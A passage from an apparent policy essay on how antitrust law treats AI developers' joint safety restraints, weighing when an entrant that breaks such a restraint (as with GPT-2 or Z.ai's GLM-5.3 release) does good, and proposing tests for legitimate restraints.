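Felstead suggests several ways to reduce that risk. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 prevents courts from treating joint research as illegal *per se*, and companies that notify the government of a venture can limit any damages to the actual loss. In the invented example about subscribers, this would mean paying $240m instead of $720m. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict what the members sell, so it may not cover a pause. He wants Congress to add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger and are transparent, limited in time and open to review. He also supports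 an exemption for sharing information about the risks of frontier models, like the one Congress passed for cyber threats in 2015.

Laboratories could also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter. The Department can reply that it does not currently intend to sue over a plan, reply that it will sue, or decline to say. Amodei and Altman could test their views of the law by submitting a concrete plan, although a favourable letter would not stop private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* from suing.

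The agencies may also issue new general guidance. They withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026, according to Mondaq. The old guidelines included a safety zone for collaborations whose members together had no more than 20 per cent of the market. A new zone of that size would do little to help pacing, since a group that small could not slow frontier development. The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

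### The case for the maverick

All these proposals assume that the restraint is worth protecting. A firm that breaks it may have a good argument against that assumption, because no one can find out whether a restraint is necessary while every firm keeps it.

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. In August two researchers published a copy they had trained themselves. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The researchers' copy made further delay harder to defend, though it did not prove that OpenAI had been wrong to be careful in February, when it knew less.

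If a maverick's release causes no harm, that can be strong evidence within weeks against a fear of frequent small accidents, but it is only weak evidence against a fear of a rare disaster. Suppose critics think an agent will delete important files in one job out of 100. If they were right, the agent would have only about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 jobs without a deletion. But an agent with a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $500bn accident would have about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without one.

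A maverick may also prevent a few companies from gaining too much power. A developer that stops releasing its best models but still uses them internally keeps the benefits for itself, and outsiders can't study the models or build a defence against them. An entrant that offers something similar to everyone reduces that advantage. Concentrated power can harm outsiders, so it belongs in the same calculation as accidents. If entry also reduced the chance of a $300bn abuse of power by half a percentage point, its expected benefit would rise by $1.5bn, and the break-even point in the worked example would rise from 0.8 to 1.1 points. This argument is strongest against limits that cover release but not internal use. It is weaker if the entrant would soon be just as dominant, or if its model would help would-be tyrants as much as everyone else.

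Finally, the entrant may have found a safer method that breaks the incumbents' rule. Suppose the incumbents' agents all ask before changing any file, and users receive 200 such requests a day and approve them without reading. An entrant's agent doesn't ask, but works on a copy of the files and lets the user undo everything. It is more autonomous, but its users may lose less data. The restraint would have allowed this design if it had specified a result, such as "no permanent change without review", instead of requiring agents to ask permission.

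These arguments justify particular releases, but they don't give every entrant a right to experiment on the public. An entrant that wants to show a fear is exaggerated can start with a small trial that outsiders can inspect. If it instead publishes the weights of a powerful model on the first day, it gives up the chance to stop if the evidence turns out badly.

### Tests of a legitimate restraint

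A restraint most deserves protection when it prevents harm to people who can't avoid that harm by choosing another product. If a careless AI agent would hurt only its buyer, and the buyer understands the risk, incumbents have little reason to decide for them.

**Can outsiders verify the restraint?** If they can't, incumbents can claim credit for a limit they don't keep or, as the car makers did, keep one they haven't disclosed.

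**Is the restraint proportionate and limited in time?** The restraint should cover the dangerous ability and as little else as possible, and it should end on a known date or when a stated condition is met. Ideally, someone other than the participating firms decides whether to extend it.

If a safety restraint raises prices, that does not prove collusion, because safety work costs money. If new tests cost $1 a month per customer and the price rises by $1, the tests explain the increase. If the price rises by $5, an investigator should look for another reason. A safety agreement should not include a clause that fixes prices directly.

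**Can outsiders join, and can they meet the standard in their own way?** *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) arose when an American fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring, which would compete with steel pipes. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held that the leading steel company could be liable to a maker of the plastic pipes, and wrote that such standards deserve favourable treatment only if the procedure keeps members with a financial interest from biasing them. A group of AI developers that sets a safety threshold should likewise publish it, let entrants help write it and leave the testing to an independent body.

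The table applies these tests to one restraint that was plainly bad, one that exists now and one that laboratories might agree on.

| Test | Car makers' emissions pact | Registration for the strongest hacking models | A joint 90-day wait before using new models in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would suffer the harm? | It prevented none and made the air dirtier | People whose computers attackers break into | Mostly outsiders, if the fears are right |
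| Verification | None | Partial; customers can see who gets access | Needs evaluators inside each laboratory |
| Proportion | None | Covers one skill, but can hinder defenders | Depends on the exemptions for safety work |
| Time limit | None; it lasted five years | None announced | 90 days for each model |
| Price or quality | Worse cars | Less useful models for unregistered customers | Slower improvement |
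| Open to outsiders | No | Each provider sets its own rules | Depends on the agreement |
| Would breaking it do good? | Yes, for buyers and outsiders | Probably not on balance | Only if the added risk is below the break-even point |

There is little reason to condemn an entrant for breaking a restraint that fails most of these tests, but if the restraint passes, the entrant should have to explain why the benefits of its release justify the added risk. An agreement can also combine good and bad terms, such as a shared safety test and a price floor. An entrant that keeps to the safety test but ignores the price floor helps its customers without harming anyone outside the agreement.

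Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is the hardest real case to judge among the mavericks considered so far. It gave everyone access to hacking capabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic offer only to registered users. Attackers whom the American companies would have refused gained a cheap way to build working attacks, but defenders gained too, as Hugging Face had from an earlier GLM model in July. The release probably helped attackers more, however, because defenders can apply for registration with the American companies, which attackers generally can't do. Nobody has counted the attacks the release enabled or helped to stop, and evidence that it helped defenders more would reverse this verdict.
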